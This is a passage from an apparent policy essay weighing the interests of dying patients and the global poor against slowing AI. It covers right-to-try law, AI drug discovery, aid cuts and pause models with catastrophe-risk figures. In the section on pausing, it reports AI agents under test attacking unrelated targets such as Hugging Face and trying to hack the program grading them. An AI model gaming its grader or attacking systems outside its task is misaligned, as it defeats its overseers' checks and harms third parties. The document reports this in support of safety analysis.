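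The FDA replied that the plan would give "almost total weight to the goal of early availability", and the Alliance sued. It won its first appeal by two judges to one in the D.C. Circuit's *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2006). Judge Judith Rogers held that the Constitution protects a dying patient's access to such drugs when she has no approved alternative. The common law had long recognised a right of self-preservation. It also made people liable if, without special justification, they stopped someone from giving another person aid necessary for her safety. The Supreme Court had accepted that a patient may refuse life-sustaining treatment. Rogers reasoned that if a patient may make a choice that will kill her, she may also take a risk that could save her. The FDA would still have had a chance to show that its policy served a compelling purpose.

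It never had to, because the full D.C. Circuit threw out that ruling in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007). The vote was 8–2, as SCOTUSblog reported. Judge Thomas Griffith, who had dissented from the earlier ruling, wrote for the majority. He found no tradition of access to unproven drugs, because American governments had regulated drugs since a Virginia law of 1736. He also denied that a drug is safe once it has passed Phase I, because the later phases test safety too. One of his examples was the deadly heart drugs in the CAST trial.

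Griffith also rejected the claim that the FDA was blocking a rescue. He argued that nobody can call a drug necessary to save a life before knowing that it works, and only about 5% of the cancer drugs that enter trials win approval. Rogers, now in the minority, answered that he had confused what is necessary with what is sufficient. If your car is speeding towards a cliff, you need to brake even though you can't know that the car will stop in time.

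Rogers seems right that a slim chance can be worth protecting when it is the only one. But an untested drug can shorten the time a patient has left, unlike braking, which won't make a crash come sooner. The two judges' real disagreement was about who should weigh that danger. Griffith left the decision to Congress and the FDA. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2008.

### Right to Try

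Politicians then gave patients much of what the court had denied them. Forty states had passed right-to-try laws before the federal Right to Try Act of May 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*. The federal Act lets people with life-threatening conditions get experimental drugs from the manufacturer without the FDA's permission.

Few companies have used the Right to Try Act. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 products supplied under the Act from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. It doesn't show how many patients took them. The Act removed the need for FDA permission, but the FDA was already allowing nearly every request. The Act didn't make companies any more willing to supply their drugs.

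Montana has gone much further, with a 2023 law that opened experimental treatments to people there whatever their medical condition, according to the law firm Duane Morris. A second law, in May 2025, created licensed centres to provide them. Clinics will be able to sell nearly any drug that has been through one Phase I trial. Gizmodo's *Montana Becomes the Right to Try Anything State* reports that supporters hope to attract medical tourists, especially for treatments that might extend life. White (2025) reported in *Morals in medicine* that legislators in both parties had doubts. *Montana's Draft Rules for Experimental Treatment Centers Under SB 535* (Norton and Chan, 2026) describes 25 rules that the state's health department proposed for the centres in April 2026. Federal law still generally bans the sale of unapproved drugs, so it is unclear how much Montana can allow on its own.

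Dying people are a small minority of voters, yet 40 state legislatures and Congress passed right-to-try laws for them. One likely reason is that the laws put almost no burden on other voters. To support an early launch of superintelligence, those other voters would have to accept a risk to their own lives.

### Having nothing left to lose

Terminally ill patients face what the Alliance called a "different risk-benefit tradeoff". A little arithmetic shows how different. Suppose a patient has L years to live. A drug has a chance s of giving him G years instead, and a chance k of killing him at once; otherwise it does nothing. Taking it gives him more expected years if

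s(G − L) > kL

If a patient has six months left and an experimental drug would give him ten years if it worked, he gains time on average as long as the drug is less than 19 times as likely to kill him as to save him. With a 5% chance of success, he breaks even at a 95% chance of immediate death. A healthy woman with 40 years ahead of her, who might gain another five, should refuse the same 5% chance if the risk of death is above about 0.6%.

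A second argument for access is that a person's body is her own and she may risk it for any reason she likes. Both arguments support access for the dying, but only the second supports it for someone in good health who visits a Montana clinic for an unproven anti-ageing drug, because she has plenty to lose.

The first argument can also understate how much dying patients have to lose. Doctors interviewed by American Medical News (2006) about the Alliance's case worried that early access could harm patients' quality of life in the time they had left. The formula counts six months as one-twentieth of ten years. But those months may be the last in which the patient is well enough to be at home with his family, and a toxic drug could make him too sick for that even if it doesn't kill him.

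Another worry is false hope. Consent means little if the patient misjudges his chances, and after Phase I hardly anyone knows what they are. The FDA concedes that doctors often have little information about an experimental drug. The agency may know more but usually can't tell them, because the information belongs to the company. As Rogers argued, an adult can still knowingly choose a treatment that is unlikely to work. That argument applies to a patient who understands that nobody knows the odds, but not to one whose doctor or clinic has overstated his chances.

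Some sellers will mislead desperate patients. In 1979 the Supreme Court refused to exempt terminally ill patients from the drug laws so they could take laetrile, a supposed cancer cure made from apricot kernels. The justices warned that "resourceful entrepreneurs" would take advantage of an unregulated market. A later trial in 178 patients found that laetrile did nothing for their cancer, and some of them showed signs of cyanide poisoning. When the Abigail Alliance sued for access to experimental drugs, companies could recover their costs on drugs they supplied before approval but couldn't make a profit. The Alliance objected that this discouraged companies from supplying them. It was probably right, but profits would also give more people a reason to mislead patients. AI developers have a similar reason to exaggerate how soon superintelligence would cure anyone.

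False hope and exploitation endanger the patient himself, so he could reply that protecting him is his own business. That reply fails when access outside the trials leaves too few people enrolled in them, as it did with the bone-marrow transplants. Nobody then learns whether the treatment works, and people who get the disease later, who each have as much to lose as he does, may die for lack of that knowledge.

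The parallel track shows that this conflict is often avoidable. If there is enough of the drug for both, giving it to patients who are too ill for a trial or live too far away does not harm the trial. The objection is strongest against a free market in drugs that have passed Phase I, because patients who could have joined a trial can buy the drug instead.

### When the risk falls on other people

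A few treatments directly endanger other people. In January 2022 surgeons in Maryland gave a dying man, David Bennett, the heart of a genetically modified pig, after the FDA authorised the operation under expanded access. He died two months later, and researchers found a pig virus in the heart. Nobody else seems to have caught it, but scientists have long worried that an animal virus could adapt to a transplant patient and then spread. US guidelines therefore call for lifelong monitoring of people who receive animal organs, and for warning their close contacts about the risk of infection. Bennett's consent to the operation could not count as consent from his family or from strangers who might be infected.

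The danger to the public from one pig heart transplant was probably tiny, and doctors could watch for an infection and try to contain it, but nobody could contain a failed launch of superintelligence.

Suppose the ten dying people in the hundred-person example all signed a form accepting the 10% risk of an immediate launch. Their consent wouldn't change how their complaints compare with those of the other ninety. They would give up any complaint about the risk to themselves, but they never had much of one, since each of them gains 52 expected years from the launch. Signing also wouldn't strengthen their complaint against waiting, because being willing to take a risk doesn't increase what someone loses by being refused it. The other ninety haven't signed, and each of them still stands to lose 8.6 years.

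The legal tradition that Rogers relied on has a similar limit. She cited an English case of 1609 that let passengers in a storm throw another man's goods overboard to save their lives. She also noted an exception from 1884, when an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy to avoid starving. The judges held that necessity was no defence for taking an innocent life. A 10% chance of killing ninety people means nine deaths on average, so an early launch is much closer to killing the cabin boy than to throwing goods overboard, even though the patient who wants it doesn't intend to kill anybody and his neighbours would probably survive.

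The Alliance also claimed quite a narrow right. It wanted the government to step aside, but it didn't ask anyone to develop a drug or pay for one. Under such a right, a patient couldn't make an AI company work faster, just as he couldn't make a drug company supply him. If a government held the company back, he could appeal to the old rule against blocking a rescue. But that rule applied only to people who blocked a rescue without special justification, and a 10% risk to everybody else looks like a good justification.

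None of this is a reason to deny him a drug that AI has already helped to design. Suppose an existing system has found a promising molecule for his cancer, and the drug has passed Phase I. If he takes it, he risks only his own life, as he would if a chemist had found it. His consent should carry the same weight, and the same worries about false hope, exploitation and the trials apply. A pause that kept such a drug from him would be very hard to justify to him, because withholding it would make his neighbours no safer and a pause on frontier AI could exempt it.

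That would help fewer people than it might seem. Compassionate use gives patients only treatments that already exist, and most of what a dying man stands to lose from slower AI is a cure nobody has found yet. If finding it requires a dangerous AI system, the search would put everyone at risk, even if the drug itself could harm only him. A treatment that could spread from person to person, such as an engineered virus, would also put others at risk. In either case he would again be asking other people to share a risk that he can accept only for himself.

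## Whether the sick and the poor would gain from faster AI

The sick patient's complaint against slowing AI depends on faster AI leading to a cure that nobody has found yet, and the poor parent's depends on the wealth from AI reaching her country. If faster AI would help them too late or not at all, neither would lose much if AI were slowed.

### What AI has done for medicine so far

By October 2026, no drug that AI had discovered or designed had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest was zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports that zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients within 16 weeks in a late-stage trial, compared with 13.9% of patients taking a rival pill. The FDA's decision is due in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope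 in Q1* (2026). People disagree about how much credit AI deserves, because Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Psoriasis is rarely fatal, and patients already have other treatments.

Rentosertib is closer to what the dying patient hopes for. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that often kills people within five years of diagnosis. In an early trial, patients on the drug gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20.3, according to IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor. The trial was small and too short to show whether anyone lived longer. The drug's maker, Insilico Medicine, has since registered a 320-patient trial. Another company, Verge Genomics, used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but it never got beyond an early trial (Bilodeau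 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) cites a paper in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery that called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". AI has become good at finding promising molecules, but like other drugs, they fail because they turn out not to help patients in Phase 2 trials. Researchers don't have enough clean data about human cells to predict this. Santoro (2026) argues that finding molecules was never the expensive or failure-prone part of making a medicine.

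According to AIAIAI.FYI, citing the FDA, about 70% of drugs typically pass Phase 1 trials, 33% of those pass Phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those pass Phase 3, so only about 6% of the drugs that enter trials pass all three. AI-designed drugs have done better than others in Phase 1, but even if all of them passed it, the overall rate would rise only to about 9%. Doubling the Phase 2 pass rate would raise the overall rate to nearly 13%.

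AI has contributed to at least one late-stage success. Moderna and Merck use it to choose which features of a patient's tumour a personalised cancer treatment should target. In a Phase 3 trial, the treatment, taken with the existing drug Keytruda, met its goals for keeping the cancer from returning or spreading. AI is only one part of the treatment, but that part matters to people with a deadly disease.

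The newest results are from much earlier in the process. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models had designed small proteins to bind to five targets, with some evidence of success for all five. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported 19%, though the two figures come from different experiments. Specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences for OpenAI's designs and helped choose which to test. A protein that binds to its target in a laboratory may still do nothing for a patient, and none of these designs has been through a clinical trial.

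Better diagnosis could help people sooner, because it doesn't require a new drug. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes a system that simulates a panel of doctors who decide what to ask a patient, order tests and revise their theories as the results come in. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system got 83% of very hard published cases right, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for the physicians.

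The study didn't test specialists, who would normally handle hospital cases as hard as those in the first set. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was also a simulation and did not show whether patients would do better. And a correct diagnosis saves a life only if a treatment exists and the patient can get it.

### What a year's delay would cost

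Developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, and AI can shorten the early discovery stage by 30% to 40%, according to The Next Web (2026). One can use figures like these to estimate roughly how much later a treatment would arrive if better AI came a year late.

Suppose a new AI system would shorten early research on a treatment by a fraction c. If the system arrives a year late, researchers still do a year's work by the old method. With the new system, that work would have taken 1 − c years, so the treatment arrives c years later.

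| What the delayed AI would have done | How much later the treatment arrives |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the drug is already in trials | No later |
| Cut early research time by 30% to 40% | 4 to 5 months |
| Cut early research time by 90% | 11 months |
| Found a treatment that nobody would otherwise find | 1 year |

The second row probably overstates the harm of a pause, because researchers already have the tools that save them 30% to 40% and could keep them during a pause on frontier AI. The last row matches what people hope superintelligence will do. The estimate also assumes that AI doesn't speed up the trials themselves. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor whom Primack and Rychlewski interviewed, expects AI to help with statistics and paperwork but not with recruiting patients at hundreds or thousands of sites. Another investor, Robert Nelsen, thinks AI will eventually transform the industry,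 but only with much more biological data and faster regulation.

The time needed for trials also changes who would lose from a delay. Suppose a cure takes eight years to get from discovery to patients. A five-year delay wouldn't hurt someone who will die within eight years, because the cure would have come too late for them anyway. The people who lose are those who would die between eight and 13 years from now. In the hundred-person example, each of the ten would do slightly better by waiting, since an early launch couldn't save them and might kill them.

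Few of the people who will die in eight to 13 years have a diagnosis today, so on Frick's view their complaints are fairly weak. Steuwer's view would strengthen the complaints of some of them, but many will die of illnesses that haven't begun.

Bostrom relies on the same obstacles when he argues that AI just short of superintelligence probably wouldn't cut death rates quickly. He says new treatments would have to pass long trials and would then take more time to reach people around the world. Yet his models assume that the death rate falls as soon as superintelligence launches successfully. He could reply that superintelligence would find much faster ways to test and manufacture drugs, but it might still take years to find out whether a treatment for ageing was safe over the long term.

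A lag between the launch of AI and the arrival of treatments hardly changes Bostrom's best launch date for the average person, because it delays the benefits equally whether the launch is early or late. If treatments took ten years to arrive and safety work removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, the risk at which launching becomes best in his basic model would fall only from 18.6% to 18.5%.

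### Medicine without superintelligence

People would lose less by waiting for superintelligence if medicine could make large gains in the meantime, as it has before. In 1996, doctors in rich countries began treating HIV with combinations of antiretroviral drugs, and the American death rate from HIV fell by nearly half the following year.

Specialised AI might produce more gains like this. OpenAI trained a small model on protein data for Retro Biosciences, a company that works on ageing. The model redesigned proteins that turn adult cells back into something like stem cells, and in laboratory dishes the new versions increased some markers of this change more than fiftyfold. But OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* warns that protein models that do well in computer tests may not do well in the real world, and a result in a dish is still far from a treatment.

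Barnett thinks medical AI won't be enough, because new medicine depends on progress in many other industries. The protein results give some support to a related claim, that general models may become better at biology than specialised ones. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature. According to 凤凰网, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the standard, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. If this continues, a later pause on general models will set medicine back more than one would today.

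Bostrom thinks an anti-ageing breakthrough without superintelligence is more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away. He also considers a case where death rates fall to their post-launch level before superintelligence is launched. With later years discounted at 3%, the best pause gets longer, but not dramatically, partly because he expects safety progress to be fastest early in the pause. With less discounting and a high initial risk, people would be willing to wait much longer.

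### How long the poor have waited

A treatment can exist for years before poor people get it. Antiretroviral drugs cost $10,000 or more per patient per year when they transformed HIV care in rich countries. At the end of 2003, about 400,000 people in low- and middle-income countries were taking them, out of roughly six million who needed them. AIDS deaths worldwide kept rising until about 2004, when they exceeded two million a year.

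Some of the delay was political. South Africa's government resisted the drugs, and Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that more than 330,000 people had died between 2000 and 2005 because the government failed to provide the drugs in time.

Lower prices and donor money, rather than a scientific discovery, ended the wait for HIV drugs in Africa. An Indian company, Cipla, offered a combination of the drugs for about $350 a year in 2001, and the US government and other donors then paid for millions of people to have them. If scientists had developed the combinations a year earlier, patients in rich countries would probably have gained a year of treatment, but patients in Africa might have gained much less.

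Vaccines have often been slow to reach poor countries too. Most low-income countries began giving babies the hepatitis B vaccine only in the 2000s, about 20 years after it became available in the United States. The United States began using a new vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia, in 2000. Rwanda was one of the first low-income countries to adopt it, in 2009. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached poor countries within months, but in such small quantities that fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that about 600,000 more people would have survived that year if every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its population.

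These waits can be much shorter. The FDA approved lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV, in June 2025, and the first doses reached Eswatini and Zambia that November. They arrived quickly because people had decided to pay for them, and donors and the manufacturer had arranged the supply in advance. Superintelligence might bring similar speed to everything, though lenacapavir did not require it.

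If new treatments take eight years to arrive, the child of the parent in extreme poverty will be past the age of five by then. The young children who would die because of a delay haven't been born yet, so a person-affecting view limited to people alive now gives their deaths no weight. Anyone who argues for speed by citing child deaths therefore has to care about future people or believe that help would arrive very soon.

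### Deaths that need no discovery

Tuberculosis killed about 1.2 million people in 2024, HIV about 630,000 and malaria about 610,000. Doctors know how to prevent or treat all three at low cost, along with the causes of most deaths among children under five.

Governments are now spending less on such measures. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025. In a Lancet study that year, Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues projected that the American cuts could cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. The projection assumes that the cuts last and that nobody else replaces the money, so the true number could be lower.

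The cuts came while companies were spending record sums on AI, so growing wealth in rich countries doesn't guarantee more help for poor ones. Anyone who says an earlier superintelligence would save these people has to explain why it would reach them when a bednet costing a few dollars hasn't. One possible explanation is that poor countries lack doctors and nurses as well as supplies, and AI could do some of the work that doctors and nurses do.

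### AI in clinics with few doctors

The best-known evidence for this comes from Penda Health, a company that runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi. In 2025, Penda and OpenAI tested a system that checked clinicians' decisions during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. They randomly assigned clinicians at 15 clinics to work with or without it, over 39,849 patient visits. Independent doctors then reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the system made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

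Among patients whose clinicians had the system, 3.8% later said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, but this difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the reduction in errors across tens of thousands of ordinary visits is a more direct benefit to poor patients than any from AI-designed drugs so far.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues found a larger effect in Pakistan, though they tested doctors on written cases instead of real patients. They gave the doctors 20 hours of training in using AI, then let half of them use GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The doctors with GPT-4o scored an average of 71%, and the rest scored 43%.

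The Kenyan system also used GPT-4o. A pause on new frontier models wouldn't have taken it away, and clinics could still adopt today's models, which are much better. In Nairobi, the system helped most after managers coached clinicians to pay attention to its warnings. For the next few years, poor patients might gain more from money spent on this kind of work than from a more capable model.

But many of them can't use any model. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 23% of people in low-income countries were online in 2025, compared with 94% in high-income countries. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 24.7% of working-age people in the global North and 14.1% in the global South had used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The gap had widened slightly since the first half of the year. Penda's clinics already had computers and electronic records, which many rural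 clinics lack.

A supporter of faster AI could reply that phones spread quickly, and that someone with a phone but no doctor can already ask an AI for advice. More than 40 million people a day describe their symptoms to ChatGPT, according to The Next Web, though patient safety organisations warn that this may be the most dangerous way to use it. The advice is most valuable to people who have nobody else to ask, but they are also the least able to check it.

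### What fast AI could cost the poor

Faster AI could also make the poor worse off, for example by taking their jobs. But in 2025 the International Labour Organization estimated that generative AI could affect about 34% of jobs in high-income countries and only 11% in low-income ones. More people in low-income countries farm or sell goods on the street, which is work a chatbot is unlikely to replace.

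The threat to her children may be greater. Countries such as India and the Philippines created millions of fairly good jobs doing office work for foreign companies, and AI can increasingly do that work. East Asian countries grew rich partly by making goods with cheap labour. If robots became cheaper than those workers, poor countries would lose the main thing they have to sell. The growth that has lifted more than a billion people out of extreme poverty since 1990 relied heavily on these two routes, so a parent can't assume that AI-driven growth would reduce poverty in her country in the same way.

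Rich countries could tax AI companies to support people who lost their jobs, but a poor country whose workers lost their jobs to a company in California would have little to tax. A slower transition would give its government more time to negotiate a share of the profits and its young people more time to find other work, but would also delay any benefits from cheaper goods and better services.

Another worry is that AI could weaken most people's bargaining power. Governments and employers have often treated people better because they needed their labour, taxes or military service. In some oil-rich states, rulers live off oil revenue and can neglect everyone else. If AI could do nearly all work, whoever controlled it might be able to neglect most of humanity in a similar way. People in extreme poverty already have little influence over the companies and governments building AI, and they could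 end up with even less.

Bostrom expects that if death rates change sharply around the time AI approaches superintelligence, they are more likely to rise than to fall. He mentions new biological weapons, swarms of armed drones and major war. He sees this risk as a reason to keep any pause short once AI is that capable, because superintelligence might end the danger. But countries with weak health systems would struggle to cope with an engineered pandemic, so for a poor country the same risk could equally be a reason to want these capabilities to arrive later, when more defences are ready.

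### If there is eventually plenty for everyone

Supporters of faster AI can accept most of this and still argue that abundance would eventually reach everyone. More than 30 million people now take the HIV drugs that almost no African could afford in 2000. If superintelligence made food, energy and medicine extremely cheap, even a little generosity would be enough to end poverty.

If the 811 million people in extreme poverty were on average $1 a day below the poverty line, closing the gap would take about $300 billion a year, measured at the same adjusted prices as the line, or roughly 0.15% of the world's output. If output grew tenfold, the share would fall to 0.015%. Even very selfish people might agree to give that much.

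But if ending extreme poverty would take only 0.15%, the world could already afford to do it, and it hasn't. The cost of getting money to the right people doesn't explain most of that failure. Making generosity cheaper would surely help, but whether it would be enough depends on who controlled the new wealth, which a rushed launch might settle badly. And if abundance would eventually reach everyone, it would also do so after a later, safer launch. The parent's complaint would then be about the extra years her family spent in poverty, which is a serious loss but much smaller than losing everything superintelligence could bring.

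Some of this uncertainty will shrink over the next few years. The most useful evidence about the patient will be whether AI-designed drugs pass Phase 2 trials more often than other drugs, and whether anyone finds a way to run good trials much faster. In the hundred-person example, the patient's complaint outweighs a healthy person's only if he has at least a 17% chance of getting a cure in time. If he has two years to live and trials continue at their present speed, his chance is very unlikely to be that high.

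Researchers could measure whether clinics that serve the poor have fewer deaths, not just fewer errors, when they use AI. They could also track whether new medicines keep reaching Africa as fast as lenacapavir did, and whether wages in poor countries rise or fall as AI takes over work those countries used to export. If medicines arrive within months and wages rise, the parent has a strong case that delay would hurt her. If medicines still take years to arrive and the export jobs disappear, faster AI may be a greater threat to her than delay.

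## How much safety a delay buys, and how its costs could be limited

In the hundred-person example, waiting five years looks better only because the catastrophe risk falls from 10% to 4%. If it stayed at 10%, hardly anyone could justify making the ten wait. Nobody has measured how fast safety work would reduce the real risk, though a few researchers have modelled it. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies and their critics argued in public about whether to slow down by weeks or by many years.

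### Pausing once the systems exist

In Bostrom's basic timing model, safety work removes the same share of the remaining risk every year. In his multiphase model, the pace can change. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system they could launch. Bostrom expects only moderate safety progress in this phase, because researchers can study only weaker systems and don't know what the final design will look like.

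Phase 2 begins when the system exists but its developers haven't released it widely. Bostrom expects very fast progress for the first few weeks or months, because researchers can run the real system under controlled conditions, look for failures, modify it, and use it to help with the research. He then allows for about a year of slower but still fast progress, several years at roughly the Phase 1 pace, and then a long period with little improvement.

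A month of waiting therefore adds the most safety just after the system is ready. For a wide range of starting risks, the best pause at that point lasts between a few months and a few years. In many of his scenarios, Bostrom would also speed up Phase 1 if he could, to reach that point sooner.

This timing matters a great deal to the patient. Suppose the hundred people already have a system they could launch at a 10% risk, and studying it for one year would cut the risk to 4%. The ten have two years to live, so they would survive the pause. By waiting, each of them could expect 1 + 0.96 × 60 = 58.6 years, compared with 54 from launching now, so they would want to wait, like everyone else. Most dying people would have no complaint about a pause that is short enough and makes the launch much safer, though some would die before it ended.

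But Bostrom assumes the early burst of progress, and his plan requires developers to keep a dangerous system under control while they study it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, argue against waiting until then to pause. They point out that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities, so developers could pass the danger point without noticing. Governments would then have to police how people use existing systems as well as how companies train new ones.

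An incident in July 2026 gives their worry some support. AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. If systems can break out of tests, studying them closely for months is also risky.

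Amodei agrees with Bostrom that researchers learn more from capable systems. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He now thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, some of the fast progress that Bostrom expects in Phase 2 is already possible.

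### A year of safety research first

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) places the delay earlier. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between an AI that can automate software engineering and one that beats top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control. Three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months, when AI speeds up the research most.

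In the model, a regulator promises that the monthly risk will never exceed a ceiling, and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival might otherwise catch up. The regulator can keep the first promise only if safety research cuts the danger from the final system by a factor of about 57, or nearly six halvings. A company that spent all its computing power on safety research could halve the danger every 2.9 months, so it would need at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule.

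Gan proposes spending a year on safety research alone and then developing AI on the original schedule. By then the company has four times as much computing power, so it can follow that schedule with an eighth of its capacity instead of half and use the rest for safety. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes.

In this version the company's customers get no AI services until month 30, so a clinic that relied on its models would have to find other models. Gan estimates the loss at 13% of the value of the services over five years. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, seven and a half months of learning would be enough, which would reduce the loss to about 4%. Neither figure includes the deaths of people waiting for a cure.

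Gan accepts that later research may be more productive, as Bostrom expects, but waiting for it leaves people unprotected. If the second half of the increase in capability takes only three months, a government that waits to see how dangerous AI becomes may have very little time to act.

### Where 80% and 6.7% come from

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country to the same model. If both countries race, the risk of catastrophe is 80%. If both keep to an agreement to stop improving their AI for 24 months, and continue their safety research, the risk falls to 6.7%.

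| Length of a mutual pause | Catastrophe risk | Reduction from the last 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | |
| 12 months | 27% | 53 points |
| 24 months | 6.7% | About 20 points |
| 36 months | 2.3% | 4.4 points |
| 48 months | 1.5% | 0.8 points |

The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It supplied the 18 months, the 75% risk for a country developing AI at full speed, and the estimates that the rival is four to eight months behind (Gan uses six) and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the rival's safety research goes half as fast as the leader's. He describes the result as a scenario rather than an estimate.

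The most important input to Gan's model is how well safety research works. He set it so that a 12-month pause by a single developer would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The 40% comes from the AI Futures Project, which was judging a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumed the figure would also apply to a pause. The model therefore can't show that delay greatly reduces risk, because Gan built that assumption into it. His two papers use the same figures, so they don't confirm each other.

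Other assumptions matter nearly as much. The 80% and 6.7% figures are both based on the assumption that the danger ends once either country reaches the final stage, perhaps because the winner can then protect everyone. If the other country's development stays dangerous until it also reaches that stage, the risk is 99% with racing and 79% after the 24-month pause. If development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, the pause only lowers the risk from 87% to 26%. Many experts would also start from a much lower risk. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put it at 5% to 10%.

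Even with Gan's high starting risk, lengthening a pause soon brings little further benefit to people alive now. Extending it from 36 to 48 months raises the chance of surviving the launch from 97.7% to 98.5%. But about 0.8% of the world's population would die of other causes in those 12 months, which cancels nearly all the gain for people who expect very long lives after a successful launch. The fourth year would mainly benefit future generations.

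The agreement also has to last. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later can catch up faster. In the model, a secret programme by the rival would catch up with the leader after 12 months if it began at the start of the pause, but after less than six months if it began two years in. The countries would need more and more monitoring to deter cheating, and at some point the monitoring would cost them more than the agreement is worth.

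In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months, before the pause has brought the risk down to 6.7%. If the treaty also required both countries to do equally good safety research, it could last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to nearly 32 months, but doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. These figures depend on numbers Gan chose to represent what each country cares about, and he says there is no evidence to guide some of them.

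### Two weeks, six weeks or many years

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI. They said that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Putting this into practice is harder, as ABC News noted in the full headline of *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

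At the end of November, Amodei gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in companies. The laws would also control the pace of development and limit how far AI can improve itself. He still thinks pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed companies could build it safely.

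*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has itself put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

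The AI Futures Project disagreed the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week wait would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay such AI by three and a half to five months. By these estimates, all of the delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

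Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing.

Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared Amodei's September plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. He now says he should have written 85 instead of 50. Even if six more generations of models separated us from the most dangerous AI, as he optimistically supposes, six waits of 14 days would add up to only 12 weeks.

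A patient with two years to live has little to fear from Anthropic's plans. At the present death rate, a three-day delay could lead to at most about 520,000 deaths. That would be terrible, but nearly everyone with two years to live would survive the delay. Such a patient could easily die before Lifland's plan ended, so they would need much better evidence that it would work.

### Whether a pause could become permanent

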